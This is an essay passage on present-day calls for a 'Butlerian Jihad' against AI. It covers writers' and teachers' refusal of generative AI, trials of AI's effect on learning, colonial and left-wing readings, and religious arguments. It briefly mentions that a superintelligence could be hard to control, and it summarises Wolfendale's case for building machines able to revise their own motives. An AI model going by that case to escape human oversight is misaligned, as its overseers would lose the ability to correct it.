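His subtitle is "It Might Be Time to Shun Generative AI", which is much milder than destroying every computer, so the "kind of" in his title is a major qualification. He keeps the revolt's hostility to counterfeit minds but drops its violence. He objects only to generative AI, not to the rest of narrow AI, which he says runs in much of modern technology. His examples of narrow AI include chess engines and vision systems that find cancerous moles. In *Why not use AI?*, a University of Connecticut academic similarly rejects generative AI but defends certain learning algorithms and analytical tools, comparing them to pocket calculators.

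The line is harder to maintain than it was in 2024. Settecase listed chatbots among the narrow systems, but current chatbots can write software, tutor in physics and plan a holiday. He also illustrated his essay with a screenshot of Google's AI overview defining generative AI. As he points out, the overview is itself generative AI. It appears in ordinary search results whether or not the person searching wants it.

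### Skipping the effort

*Dispatch from the Trenches of the Butlerian Jihad* applies the phrase to teaching. It appeared on solarshades.club, which Soho Press' *Andrew Dana Hudson* identifies as the newsletter of Hudson, a speculative fiction writer who teaches writing in Arizona. According to an unsigned online summary of the piece, Hudson's main complaint is that students use AI to avoid the mental effort that learning requires, and plagiarism is only part of that problem. Teaching has also become more adversarial, because teachers must wonder who or what wrote an essay before they comment on it.

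Hudson compares this to using a forklift at the gym. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang uses the same image in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, when he discusses students who have ChatGPT write their essays. The comparison is a good one because teachers assign essays for the effect that writing has on students and don't need the essays themselves, just as nobody at a gym needs the weights moved.

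Hudson's other comparison is with laudanum, an opium tincture that many people became addicted to in the nineteenth century. This comparison fits much less well, since skipping an essay doesn't cause withdrawal. His modest remedy is to have students do assignments with pen and paper.

Some academics want their institutions to refuse AI as well. In June 2025, an *Open Letter* (2025) asked Dutch universities to stop the uncritical adoption of AI and reconsider their financial ties with AI companies. It compared the technology industry to the tobacco and petroleum industries, and said its signatories' job was not "to police or promote cheating". In December, Public Books' *Four Frictions* (2025) called for resistance to the AI industry's "ongoing capture of higher education". By contrast, Ohio State University now requires every first-year student to study the use of AI, according to Mystery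 AI Hype Theater 3000's *Back to School is Better Without "AI"* (2025).

### AI use as a disgrace

Hudson also describes a feeling among creative people, from Tumblr users to Pulitzer Prize winners, that any involvement with AI threatens a person's integrity. He cites anti-AI clauses in book contracts and loud opposition at Comic-Con.

In *my open letter to that open letter about ai in writing and publishing* (2025), the novelist Chuck Wendig answered a writer who had urged colleagues to adapt so that they would stay "viable and competitive". She had deliberately used AI in her letter to demonstrate its value for business communication. Wendig complained that he had no idea how much of the letter a human had written. He then certified that his own post was entirely human-written, "flaws and all".

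A contributor to the blog of the literary magazine EPOCH considers AI art an insult to its audience, because the person behind it expects to move people without trying. The contributor also thinks people who submit AI writing despise the literary world and see it as a contest for attention. That may be true of someone who sends out fifty generated stories a week, but it seems implausible for a novelist who asked a chatbot to check a chapter's grammar. A community that condemns any use of AI treats both the same.

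The English writer Paul Kingsnorth has turned the mood into a campaign, Writers Against AI. It asks writers for three pledges:

- they will not use AI in their work as writers;
- they will not support writers who do;
- they will support writers, illustrators, editors and others whose work is entirely human-made.

In *against AI?*, the critic Alan Jacobs asks whether he qualifies as a writer who refuses to use generative AI, and finds that the answer depends on what counts as his work as a writer. He consults Anthropic's chatbot Claude several times a week about things like an Alfredo sauce recipe and the Chicago Cubs' prospects. None of this goes into his books, but he could easily ask Claude about something that does.

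### Bowling's uprising

Nate Bowling, a former high school teacher from Tacoma who lives in Abu Dhabi, expects the resistance to grow into an uprising against thinking machines. In *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and Our Own*, written in spring 2026 after he picked up one of the Dune prequels, he is surprised that Herbert set the revolt so far in the future and thinks ours is coming "much, much sooner". He mentions two attacks on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and says he endorses neither.

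Bowling's evidence is mostly about demand. He cites a Pew survey in which 17 percent of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. He adds that OpenAI boasts of 900 million users but reportedly has only 50 million who pay, and concludes that "consensual adoption is abysmal". The user figures don't support that conclusion, because hundreds of millions of people chose to use the chatbot, even if most won't pay for something they can get free. The survey is better evidence of discontent, but a low opinion of AI isn't enough for an uprising. People can dislike what a technology is doing to their country and still use it every day, as they do with cars and social media.

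He also denies three things that he says AI companies claim. The progress of 2026 has treated them differently:

| The claim Bowling denies | How his denial stood in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI can do anything a human can do | Literally correct, but largely overtaken as a reason to dismiss AI |
| AI is the future of every industry | Unsettled, though already doubtful for software |
| AI will take everybody's job | Correct so far |

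The claim that AI can't do people's work is still true of all work taken together, but it is now a bad guide to whether AI can do a particular task at a desk. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR (November 2026) reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In December, an unreleased Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. Models still make mistakes that people wouldn't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave models questions that people find easy, and the five best averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently. As for jobs, US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026.

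In *Butlerian Jihad*, the programmer Idiomdrottning lists problems with the ChatGPT of the day but is careful to tie them to that version, to avoid basing an objection to language models on their current faults. This is prudent, because anyone who refuses AI over its bad writing has a reason to start using it once the writing improves.

### Work that matters because a person did it

The more durable argument is that some work is valuable because a person did it, and that people who hand such work over to AI become weaker. The second claim echoes the Reverend Mother's remark about the crutch.

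In a speech that the computer scientist Cal Newport describes, the novelist Brandon Sanderson tried to work out why AI-generated art turns his stomach. He considered the economic and environmental harms but found that he would object even if AI used fewer resources. He concluded that making a book changes the person who makes it, and that a writer who generates one gets the product without the change. Sanderson's objection goes further than Hoel's worry that machines will debase people by outdoing them, since it would hold even if the machine's novels were terrible.

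Warner (2026), in *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing*, takes the stricter view that writing is inherently human, and that someone who lets ChatGPT produce the first draft, or uses it as a brainstorming partner, has changed writing into something else. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, thinks users may not be able to tell whether the ideas are still theirs, though many would reply to Warner that they are.

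No experiment could show whether a novel is worth more because a person wrote it. People already care about origins in other cases, such as when they prefer a child's drawing to a better one from a shop, so preferring human-made novels isn't silly. The preference is weaker for writing that nobody values as anyone's expression, such as an insurance form, which is no worse if no person wrote it.

According to Krause's *I'm a College Professor Too; I'll Take Joe Cruz's Bait*, the philosopher Joe Cruz accepts that writing is useful but disputes that it is the best way to develop thinking, an idea he says goes back only to a teaching movement of the 1970s. If Cruz is right, teachers may be defending the wrong exercise. But students would still have to do any replacement themselves, whether debate, proof or oral examination, because having AI do it would not develop their thinking.

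### What the experiments found

Several researchers have tested whether people get weaker when they use AI. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. In four mathematics sessions, some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without help.

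The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, and the hinting version raised them by 127 percent. In the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had one. Students who had received hints did about as well as the students with books, so the hints prevented the harm but did not improve exam scores.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found something similar among working adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants. They had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks either. Within that group, programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts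 scored far higher than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the programmers themselves.

Another trial found a clear benefit. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Gregory Kestin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 194 Harvard undergraduates took two physics lessons, one in a well-run class and the other at home with an AI tutor. The instructors had designed the tutor to go one step at a time and had given it worked solutions. Students typically learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. They were tested straight after the lessons, so the results give little evidence of what they remembered a month later.

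*Learning not cheating* (Benjamin Lira and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that should bother the refusers most. Adults practised writing cover letters with or without an AI tool and then wrote one alone. Those who had practised with AI put in less effort but improved more, and they were still ahead the next day. Participants who only read an AI-written example did equally well, which suggests that people learned from seeing a good letter. Cover letters are formulaic, so the result may not hold for essays or novels, but it contradicts the view that less struggle always means less learning.

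Taken together, the trials support Hudson's complaint about students who skip the effort and give no support to treating every use as harmful. The damage appears when the machine supplies the answer to someone who is still learning to find it. (The models in the two trials that found harm are also well behind current ones. Better models could make better tutors, and they also make it more tempting to let them do everything.)

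None of these trials shows that an accomplished novelist would lose a skill she already has. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that spots growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study had no control group, so some other change in those months may have caused the drop. The software was a specialised vision system, much like the mole detector on Settecase's list of narrow AI, so if the doctors did lose skill, refusing only generative AI would not have prevented it.

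### Whether scattered refusal can work

A student who does her own work learns from it even if everyone else in the class cheats. But refusing to use AI can badly hurt her grade, because she competes with classmates who hand in polished essays after ten minutes.

A teacher can remove that penalty by setting the same conditions for the whole class, but Interrupted Thoughts' *Too many thoughts about AI in the classroom* (2025) warns that a blanket ban commits a teacher to policing everyone's honesty with flawed tools in order to catch a few offenders. Pen and paper largely avoids the policing. But a student writing in The Point describes one class where quizzes replaced essays, and a history course with a reputation for teaching writing that replaced the option of a final paper with a supervised, handwritten exam. Those teachers kept AI out by giving up much of the writing they wanted to protect,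 whereas Hudson's version is better because his students still write.

Writers face a harder problem, because they don't control what other people publish. In *Let Them Eat Slop*, Azia complains that AI has made everyone in her community suspicious of everyone else "while somehow doing almost nothing to slow the people" who churn out generated work. Honest writers fear disgrace because they have reputations to lose, but someone publishing under a dozen invented names doesn't.

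The refusers respond by acting together. Kingsnorth's second and third pledges direct readers' and writers' support towards human work, which could preserve a market for it even if the rest of publishing adopts generative AI. In *We need solidarity across creative industries*, the technologist Ben Werdmuller endorses a rule that artists and writers who don't want a machine to replace them shouldn't use generated work from other fields. A novelist who follows it pays an illustrator for her cover. Publishers and magazines can go further by writing the rule into contracts and submission guidelines, though they still have to detect violations.

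The Dutch signatories' comparison with tobacco suggests that refusing to use generative AI can make rules easier to introduce but is a poor substitute for them. Smokers who quit improved their own health and helped make smoking less respectable, but smoking also declined because governments taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors.

The education writer Marc Watkins takes the middle position that AI is "unavoidable, not inevitable". Students will encounter AI whatever their teachers decide, but a university can still choose whether to put it in every course. Krause, in *Marc Watkins is right; my flavor of AI skepticism*, agrees with him and shares his unease about teachers dividing into those who adopt AI and those who refuse it.

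Refusal is least effective against the dangers that worried earlier critics of AI, because a laboratory can build a superintelligence even if no novelist buys its products. If Bowling's figures are right, about 17 in 18 of OpenAI's users pay nothing, and answering their questions costs the company money. Even a boycott by ordinary users would then, at first, save the company money on most of them.

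## Two left-wing readings: Syed Mustafa Ali and Liam Mullally

Refusing to use AI leaves the companies that build it in place. Syed Mustafa Ali and Liam Mullally, two left-wing writers who have taken up Herbert's phrase, want a fight over power instead, though they disagree about whether the machines are the enemy. Ali lectures in computing at the Open University in Britain and studies how race, religion and politics bear on technology, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Syed Mustafa Ali*. Mullally has a doctorate in cultural studies and works at the Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, according to *Liam Mullally*, his profile on the website of the European research project CAPONEU.

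Syed Mustafa Ali and Liam Mullally both draw on the fact that Samuel Butler was a settler in a British colony when he proposed his war on machines. Ali takes up the idea of a Butlerian Jihad on behalf of colonised people, while Mullally thinks the left should stop imagining a war between humans and machines.

### Butler as a colonist

The Press published Butler's letter in June 1863, a month before British troops invaded the Waikato, a Māori region of New Zealand's North Island. Butler farmed far to the south and was writing about machines, but he used the language of empire. He asked who would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth" and predicted that people would find themselves "the inferior race".

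In *The Prospect of Butlerian Jihad*, an essay from early 2026, Mullally calls this framing "explicitly supremacist". On this reading, Butler could picture humans and machines only as rivals, one of which had to dominate the other, because he thought in the same terms as the colony around him. (Roughly) Daily's *I tend to think that most fears about A.I. are best understood* reprints passages from the essay, along with Patrick Tanguay's summary of it from his newsletter, Sentiers.

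Butler's wording supports Mullally, but it's less clear that Butler shared the outlook. The letter also predicts that people will be better off under the machines' "beneficent rule" than in their "present wild state". Butler is describing the colonisers as they often described the peoples they ruled. It is at least as plausible that the letter is a joke at the expense of empire. H. G. Wells used the same reversal in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), comparing the Martians' treatment of England with what Europeans had done in Tasmania.

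Race and labour come up more openly in *Erewhon*. The narrator tries to convert his native guide, Chowbok, to Christianity. In the last chapter he proposes a company that would ship Erewhonians to the sugar plantations of Queensland, where they would earn money for the shareholders and have their souls saved. Butler plainly expects readers to see through the scheme. The novel therefore offers plenty of material to Ali (2025), whose *A Butlerian Hauntology* looks for Butler's unstated ideas about class and race, and for "Othering", the habit of treating a group as alien and inferior.

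Lee Konstantinou finds a racial echo in Herbert too. Konstantinou thinks "Man may not be replaced", one of the principles that Herbert's religious scholars keep from the revolt, resonates with the white nationalist slogan "You will not replace us". Herbert published his line in 1965, long before marchers made the slogan famous at Charlottesville in 2017.

None of this makes a present-day ban racist or colonial. Sanderson's objection to generated novels does not depend on Butler's time outside England. The history is useful mainly as a warning to check whom a campaigner means by "humanity".

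### From the Crusades to AI

*A Butlerian Hauntology* appeared in June 2025 in *ReOrient*, a Pluto Journals title that describes itself as a peer-reviewed journal of Critical Muslim Studies. In it, Ali asks whether the story of the Jihad could help motivate an "Islamicate" response to AI. (The word covers the wider culture of Muslim societies, including their non-Muslim members.) He describes his argument as nested. It begins inside *Dune*, then moves out to Butler's novel, the Luddites, and finally the present.

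The French philosopher Jacques Derrida coined "hauntology" in *Spectres of Marx* (1993) as a pun on ontology, the study of what exists. Writing just after the fall of the Soviet Union, he argued that communism would go on troubling capitalism as a kind of ghost. As Houseman puts it, Derrida's communism "haunts from the future". Perlego's *What is Hauntology?* (2023) gives a broader definition, covering whatever is no longer, is not yet, or may never be.

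The Butlerian Jihad suits hauntology well because it lies in the distant past of Herbert's characters and the distant future of his readers, and people already invoke it though it never happened. Ali also applies hauntology to Luddism, a defeated movement in which he still sees possibilities.

He starts with Herbert's vocabulary, saying in the abstract of *A Butlerian Hauntology* that Herbert conflates jihad with crusade. Herbert's glossary confirms this. The entry that Sci Phi Journal reprints defines the Butlerian Jihad as a "crusade", and a separate entry defines "jihad" as a religious crusade. But jihad is an Arabic word for striving, which Muslims use for moral effort as well as for war, while the Crusades were wars that popes authorised, beginning in 1095.

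The distinction matters to Ali because he thinks European colonialism grew out of the Crusades. Many scholars of colonialism date the modern world order from Columbus's voyage of 1492, but in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024), Ali starts four centuries earlier. Drawing on the historian Tomaž Mastnak, he argues that Christian Europe formed its identity in opposition to Muslims and that the Crusades gave later conquerors a template.

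Ali's evidence includes the debate at Valladolid in 1550 and 1551, in which two Spanish scholars, Las Casas and Sepúlveda, debated the humanity of the American Indians. According to Mastnak, both men organised their reasoning around "the Turk". Ali sees the same template in the spread of data collection, surveillance and security systems that depend on AI.

The other half of his theory is about who counts as human. Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer from Martinique, described a line that white colonisers drew between themselves, as full human beings, and everyone else. Ali thinks that when people below the line successfully claim their humanity, many white people feel threatened, a recurring condition he calls "White Crisis". One response is to try to stay above everyone else by becoming more than human, and transhumanism and AI offer a way to do that. Ali describes this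 as whiteness trying to turn into AI.

Ali adds a theory of sovereignty from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi party member, who defined the sovereign as whoever can suspend the law. Schmitt thought modern states had inherited this position from God. Ali calls it the "God-spot" and thinks whiteness, in the form of AI, is trying to occupy it.

In the 2025 abstract, Ali describes AI as a colonising force that its users deploy "along necropolitical lines" against the wretched of the earth, a phrase that is also the title of Fanon's best-known book, about colonised people. "Necropolitics" is the philosopher Achille Mbembe's term for the power to decide who may live and who must die. In the 2024 paper, Ali glosses "necropolitical" as "extermination".

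He gives few examples, but a possible one comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is right, officers used software to help decide which members of a population soldiers could kill, and "necropolitical" is a fair word for that.

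### How far Ali endorses action

Ali's 2024 paper ends with *Dune*. He says he is "gesturing toward" what may be the most appropriate response to AI, then introduces the Butlerian Jihad. In his last sentence, the wretched of the earth answer the crusades of "the machine" with jihad. Herbert used the two words interchangeably, but Ali uses "crusade" for the attack and "jihad" for the resistance to it.

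He endorses opposing AI here and clearly chose a militant image for it. But he doesn't name a target or say whether the resistance would consist of laws, strikes, boycotts, sabotage or war.

Ali takes up the practical question more directly in the later article. According to the abstract, he reframes Luddism "along fugitive and decolonial lines" and closes by asking what people would be doing if they called for such a jihad now and carried it out. In Black studies, "fugitive" recalls people who escaped from slavery and, by extension, anyone who leaves a system to build a life outside it instead of asking for better treatment. A fugitive Luddism would presumably involve withdrawing from AI more than taking control of it. In the abstract, Ali presents these ideas as something to explore, and he neither recommends nor rejects violence.

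Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, makes a more definite demand on Islamic grounds. In *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), he wants individuals and communities to remain able to refuse AI in their infrastructure, products and institutions. A legislature could make this law, for example by requiring public services to offer an option that doesn't involve an AI system.

Herbert is an awkward ally for Ali, because the wretched already respond with jihad in *Dune*. The Fremen, an oppressed desert people, follow Paul Atreides to war across the universe, and in *Dune Messiah* (1969) Paul puts the dead at 61 billion. Herbert meant this as a warning about holy wars and the heroes who lead them.

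Herbert's politics are awkward for Ali too. New Lines Magazine's *Frank Herbert, the Republican Salafist* challenges the assumption that Islamic thought must belong to the left. It cites the political theorist Roxanne Euben, who found that Western critiques of rationalism, including conservative ones, parallel those of Islamic fundamentalists. Ali says he chose Herbert partly because Herbert "appears to have taken political theology seriously". That is true, but someone can take political theology seriously and reach very different political conclusions from Ali's.

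### Whether AI is colonial in itself

Some critics describe AI as a tool that serves colonial interests. Ali goes further and suggests that it might be more useful to think of AI as "colonial in and of itself". If that were true, nobody could decolonise AI, so fairer training data and different owners would not be enough, and the obvious remedy would be to get rid of it.

Most of his evidence concerns what people now do with AI. Surveillance and policing systems show how states and companies treat the people they monitor, and these systems would be just as objectionable whatever AI's history. His main example of power above the law is the United Nations' failure to agree a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he blames on powerful states such as the United States and China. But in that example, the power above the law belongs to the states, which want to own the weapons.

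Ali also calls AI a "social mirror", because its training data reflect the violence of the society that produced them. This counts against the stronger claim, since a system that other people trained on different data for different purposes could turn out differently.

He does offer one argument about the nature of AI, following the scholar Dilan Mahendran. He says that AI rests on computation, that computation rests on rationality, and that rationality is opposed to race along Fanon's line of the human. European philosophers did deny that colonised people could reason, and used this to justify ruling them. But if everything that rests on rationality is colonial, then bookkeeping and vaccine trials are colonial too.

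The history of computation also begins too early for Ali's argument. The word "algorithm" comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a mathematician in ninth-century Baghdad, who worked at the centre of the Islamicate world more than two hundred years before the First Crusade. Ali could reply that modern rationality differs from what came before it, a transition he mentions in a footnote. But then the fault would lie in what Europeans did with computation, and other people might use it differently.

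Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths whose book *Resisting AI* Ali discusses, also sees the problem in the mathematics. The seminar summary in the University of Essex's *An anti-fascist approach to AI means decomputing* (2024) describes "inevitable harms" and eugenic and authoritarian thinking that runs through AI's mathematical operations, uses and ideologies. This view has some basis, since Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were both eugenicists, and a program that scores people by correlation treats each of them as a specimen of a type. But researchers use much the same mathematics to predict the shapes of proteins, without lowering anyone's standing. The harm McQuillan describes comes from sorting people, and a law could forbid that without banning AI.

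New Zealand has since produced a good test case for the claim that AI is colonial in itself. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of the country, recorded volunteers speaking te reo Māori and trained a speech recognition system on the recordings, which it keeps under Māori control. Colonial schools had punished children for speaking the language. If the claim is right, this project must be colonial too, which seems perverse. Ali could object that Te Hiku depends on chips from an American company. That dependence is a real problem, but countries and communities can reduce it.

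China is a harder case for Ali's claim that we should think of AI "as white supremacy". In 2019 Human Rights Watch described how police in Xinjiang used a data system to flag Muslim residents for investigation. This is strong evidence for Ali's view that states turn such systems on subject peoples, and on Muslims in particular, but poor evidence for his view that the power behind them is whiteness. He defines whiteness partly as a background standard, so he could say that the Chinese state has adopted it. But if any dominant power counts as white, it's hard to see what could disprove the claim.

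Elsewhere Ali is less sure of the stronger claim. In his Open University talk *Decolonising Computing?*, he explained that the question mark signalled ambivalence, "possibly agnosticism", about whether computing can be decolonised, and said people should judge such things case by case. In 2016 he defined decolonial computing as asking "who is doing computing, where they are doing it", and what computing therefore means (quoted in slides from the University of Edinburgh, 2025). If the meaning of computing depends on who does it and where, AI could mean something different if other people built or used it.

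Ali's evidence shows that powerful states and companies use AI in colonial ways, but not that AI must be colonial. Even this weaker conclusion supports banning armies from picking human targets by algorithm and police from flagging people by religion. Those bans don't require a theory of what AI essentially is.

### A mood in search of a politics

Mullally begins with people's anger about technology, which he describes as a "structure of feeling". The Welsh critic Raymond Williams used that phrase for what people of a period feel in common before they have worked it out as a doctrine. According to Tanguay's summary, reprinted by (Roughly) Daily, the present feeling covers AI, surveillance, technology oligarchs and "enshittification", the writer Cory Doctorow's word for the way online services get worse as their owners squeeze more money from users. Mullally thinks this unease hasn't yet become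 a coherent politics, and that neo-Luddism comes closest.

He credits the neo-Luddites with drawing attention to exploitation, but he complains that they tend to treat technology as "some abstract and impenetrable evil" and retreat into fixed ideas of what a human being is. The writer Nathan Schneider has a related doubt. In *What comes after Luddism?*, he examines the limits of building resistance to big technology companies around the Luddites.

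Mullally had noticed the change of mood earlier, in *Digital horizons* (2023). There he took up the political theorist Jeremy Gilbert's view that by 2017 the British left had become sensibly ambivalent about technology, finding it useful without expecting magic from it. Mullally thought that after the left's defeat in 2019 much of this ambivalence had given way to "a generalised technological pessimism". *Technology and Socialist Strategy* (2015), an article in the American magazine Jacobin, had already made a similar complaint. It sympathises with radicals who had grown tired of hearing that an app would fix inequality, but argues that their suspicion is unfair to the socialist tradition of thinking about technology.

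Some anti-tech feeling had already become law by the time Mullally wrote. Dee (2026), in *The arrogance of the tech-skeptics*, a column for The Spectator, reports that roughly half of US states have some form of age limit on social media or pornography, and that Australia has barred children under 16 from social media platforms. Dee doesn't admire the trend and wonders whether the anti-tech project is "itself a product". Those laws concern children and phones more than AI, and the left didn't lead the push for them. Mullally says the feeling is "there for the taking", and by his own account others could take it just as easily as the left.

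### Tools and human nature

His main philosophical argument comes from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that technology is part of what made humans human, an idea usually called "originary technicity". In the first volume of *Technics and Time* (1994), Stiegler retells a Greek myth in which the Titan Epimetheus hands out fur, claws and speed to the animals and has nothing left for humans. His brother Prometheus steals fire and craft for them to make up for the mistake. Stiegler uses the myth to argue that humans never had a complete nature before they had tools. They make up for what they lack with tools, which then change them.

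He also drew on prehistory. Human ancestors were making stone tools about 3.3 million years ago, and our own species is only about 300,000 years old, so our hands and brains evolved in creatures that already used tools. Tools also carry memory, because someone who finds an axe or a book can learn from people who died long ago, which no animal can do through its genes. If this is right, humans have never existed without technology, and there is no technology-free human to defend. Mullally calls opposition to technology as such an "ontological confusion", meaning that its supporters are mistaken about what kind of beings they are.

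Butler made a similar argument himself in 1865, and again in *Erewhon*, when he treated machines as extra limbs. That argument counters much of his own letter of 1863, to which Mullally traces the war between humans and machines.

*Against the Megamachine*, a text on The Anarchist Library, contains a good objection to this line of thought. It argues that the picture of man as a "tool user" is itself a product of the industrial age, and that it mistakes a part of human life for the whole, leaving out language, ritual and dreams. When archaeologists first saw the cave paintings at Altamira in Spain, they thought the paintings were a hoax, because they assumed people with such simple equipment couldn't have made such fine art.

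Stiegler's defenders can answer that he counts paint, writing and ritual objects as technology too. But the broader the definition, the less useful it is for thinking about AI. If cave painting counts, humans have always used technology, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to build a superintelligence.

The charge that critics of AI assume a fixed human nature is fair for some of them. Hoel defines the human by its origins when he lists what makes strong AI an abomination, and his later wish to keep humanity human reflects the same view. The charge also fits Kingsnorth. *The Machine and its Enemies* (2026), a conference paper about him, describes his view that progress has become a form of total capture by technology.

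It fits other critics badly. Sanderson thinks that making a book changes the person who makes it, which is almost Stiegler's own view of how tools affect their users. Bowling is angry at companies. People who fear extinction need to assume nothing about human nature except that humans can die. Even a defence of the fictional Jihad can do without a theory of human nature. Novara Media's *The Dune Films Are the Most Important of the 2020s*, a sympathetic left-wing reading, connects the Jihad with the critic Neil Postman's idea of "technopoly", a society that has stopped asking what technology does for people and adapts people to the technology. Someone who accepts that tools have always shaped humans can still object to such a society.

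Ali has his own reason to distrust appeals to humanity, because on Fanon's account colonisers reserved the word for themselves. He might well ask whose mind is meant in the commandment against making a machine in the likeness of "a human mind". But he tries to reclaim the Jihad for the people colonisers excluded from humanity, while Mullally questions the line between humans and machines.

People who reject the idea of a pure humanity can still disagree about what to do about AI. Tanguay discusses Mullally's essay beside *Geist in the machine*, in which Peter Wolfendale also rejects the romantic view that some part of human thought must always be beyond machines. Wolfendale concludes that people should build machines with real autonomy, able to question and revise their own motives. He fears a future in which obedient systems make everyone's choices and leave people unchanged, and calls such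 a system "a slave so abject it masters us". Hoel opposes strong AI partly because its makers would have slaves, but Wolfendale wants to free those slaves by making them persons. Tanguay says he can't agree unless people first have a completely different relationship to technology and capital.

### Whether the argument tells against a ban

Mullally's argument is effective against people who oppose technology as such, but few people in this debate do. Hoel and Settecase both exempt some kinds of AI, and even the Erewhonians kept their oldest machines.

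People can reject a particular tool even though they have always lived with tools. Dozens of countries have banned asbestos without appealing to the idea of a pure humanity that existed before buildings.

If anything, originary technicity makes a ban easier to justify. If tools help to make people what they are, then choosing tools is partly choosing what people will become, and a society has good reason to choose carefully. Stiegler thought so too. He called technology a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both a remedy and a poison, and worried that people lose their knowledge and skill when they hand them over to machines, a loss he called "proletarianisation". Hudson makes much the same complaint about students who use AI to skip the effort, and the trials with Turkish students and with programmers give it some support.

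Mullally doesn't rule out a ban either. He opposes the "complete rejection of technology", but he wants to see "the short-circuiting of one kind of technology and the development of another". A law against training systems above a certain size would be one way to do the first. He rejects the reason behind Herbert's commandment, that a thinking machine trespasses on something that belongs to humans by nature. His objection wouldn't apply to a ban based on deaths, wages or pollution.

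He would rather fight the economic logic that determines which machines companies build and how they use them. This is clearly the right target for some of the harms. (Roughly) Daily's post also quotes the journalist Max Read, who argues that floods of AI-generated text come from the system that had already produced high-volume blogs and fake news pages on Facebook. If a website earns money per click, its owner will fill it with the cheapest text available. Changing how the site earns money would do more to prevent this than asking the owner to respect the human spirit.

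In the preface to *Transforming Technology* (2002), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg complains that the debate has split between those who defend progress in the name of reason and those who defend "humanity" against machines. He thinks both sides tend to assume that the technology itself is fixed, and he asks whether people could redesign it. Redesign requires more than a change of ownership, a point Gabriel Levy made to a socialist audience in 2013. In *Humanity and technology*, Levy criticises the assumption that the way past capitalism is to take over the existing machines, and he thinks the left should learn from people who also objected to how employers used the machines.

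An economic explanation is weaker for the danger that worries Yudkowsky and, in his later writing, Hoel. Competition for profit helps explain why companies are rushing to build a superintelligence, but not why it would be hard to control. Losing control of one would be just as dangerous if the laboratory were publicly owned. A government could therefore reform the industry thoroughly and still need to prohibit some of what the industry builds.

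Mullally's strategy also has a timing problem. Overland, an Australian magazine, recounts an exchange between two Luddites in which John Booth said that machinery might be man's chief blessing if society "was differently constituted", and George Mellor asked what use such sermons were to starving men. Mullally is on Booth's side. He wants a coalition against capital that understands the technology well enough to change its direction, and he warns that abandoning the field means losing before the contest begins. Such a coalition could take decades to form, while AI companies release stronger models every few months. A moratorium on the most dangerous systems might give it time to form.

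## Religious arguments for and against a ban

A moratorium lasts only as long as governments keep renewing it, but the ban in *Dune* has lasted about ten thousand years, partly because people there treat it as scripture. Plough's *Maniacal Visions* describes it as a "religious injunction" with profound effects on the novel's social, political and technological order. Hoel wanted opposition to AI to have some of the same force when he told its opponents to "get religion".

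Herbert's wording echoes the Bible's commandment against idols, which begins "Thou shalt not make unto thee any graven image, or any likeness". His history of the revolt includes a false god, the "god of machine-logic" that *On the Origins of Dune's Butlerian Jihad* mentions. Vatican officials expressed a similar fear about real AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note of January 2025. They warned that people may look to AI for what they should seek in God, and that it might prove more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or seem to.

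The prohibition of idolatry is a good religious reason not to worship AI, but a weaker reason not to build it. The biblical commandment against making images also forbids bowing down to them, and most Christians take it to allow statues that nobody worships. A believer could likewise refuse to treat a chatbot as an oracle and still let a program read X-rays.

A religious ban therefore needs a further argument that making the machine is wrong. The best-known religious story about an artificial man doesn't include one. In the Talmud, a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. The story contains no criticism of Rava for making the creature. Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi reasoned that Zeira had not committed murder either, because the creature had not come from a mother's womb. Hoel also noticed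 that a machine has no mother, but he concluded that nobody should make such a machine.

### Isaac Young on saying no

Isaac Young, a science fiction and fantasy author, wrote *What 'Dune' teaches us about human achievement and the dangers of AI* for The Blaze, an American conservative outlet. The subheading raises the question of whether people will need their own Butlerian Jihad once machines start making life-and-death decisions. Young writes that the fictional revolt began when a machine decreed an abortion, a detail that comes from *The Dune Encyclopedia* and not from Herbert's novels. He takes the decree to mean that humanity was losing its sovereignty as well as its usefulness.

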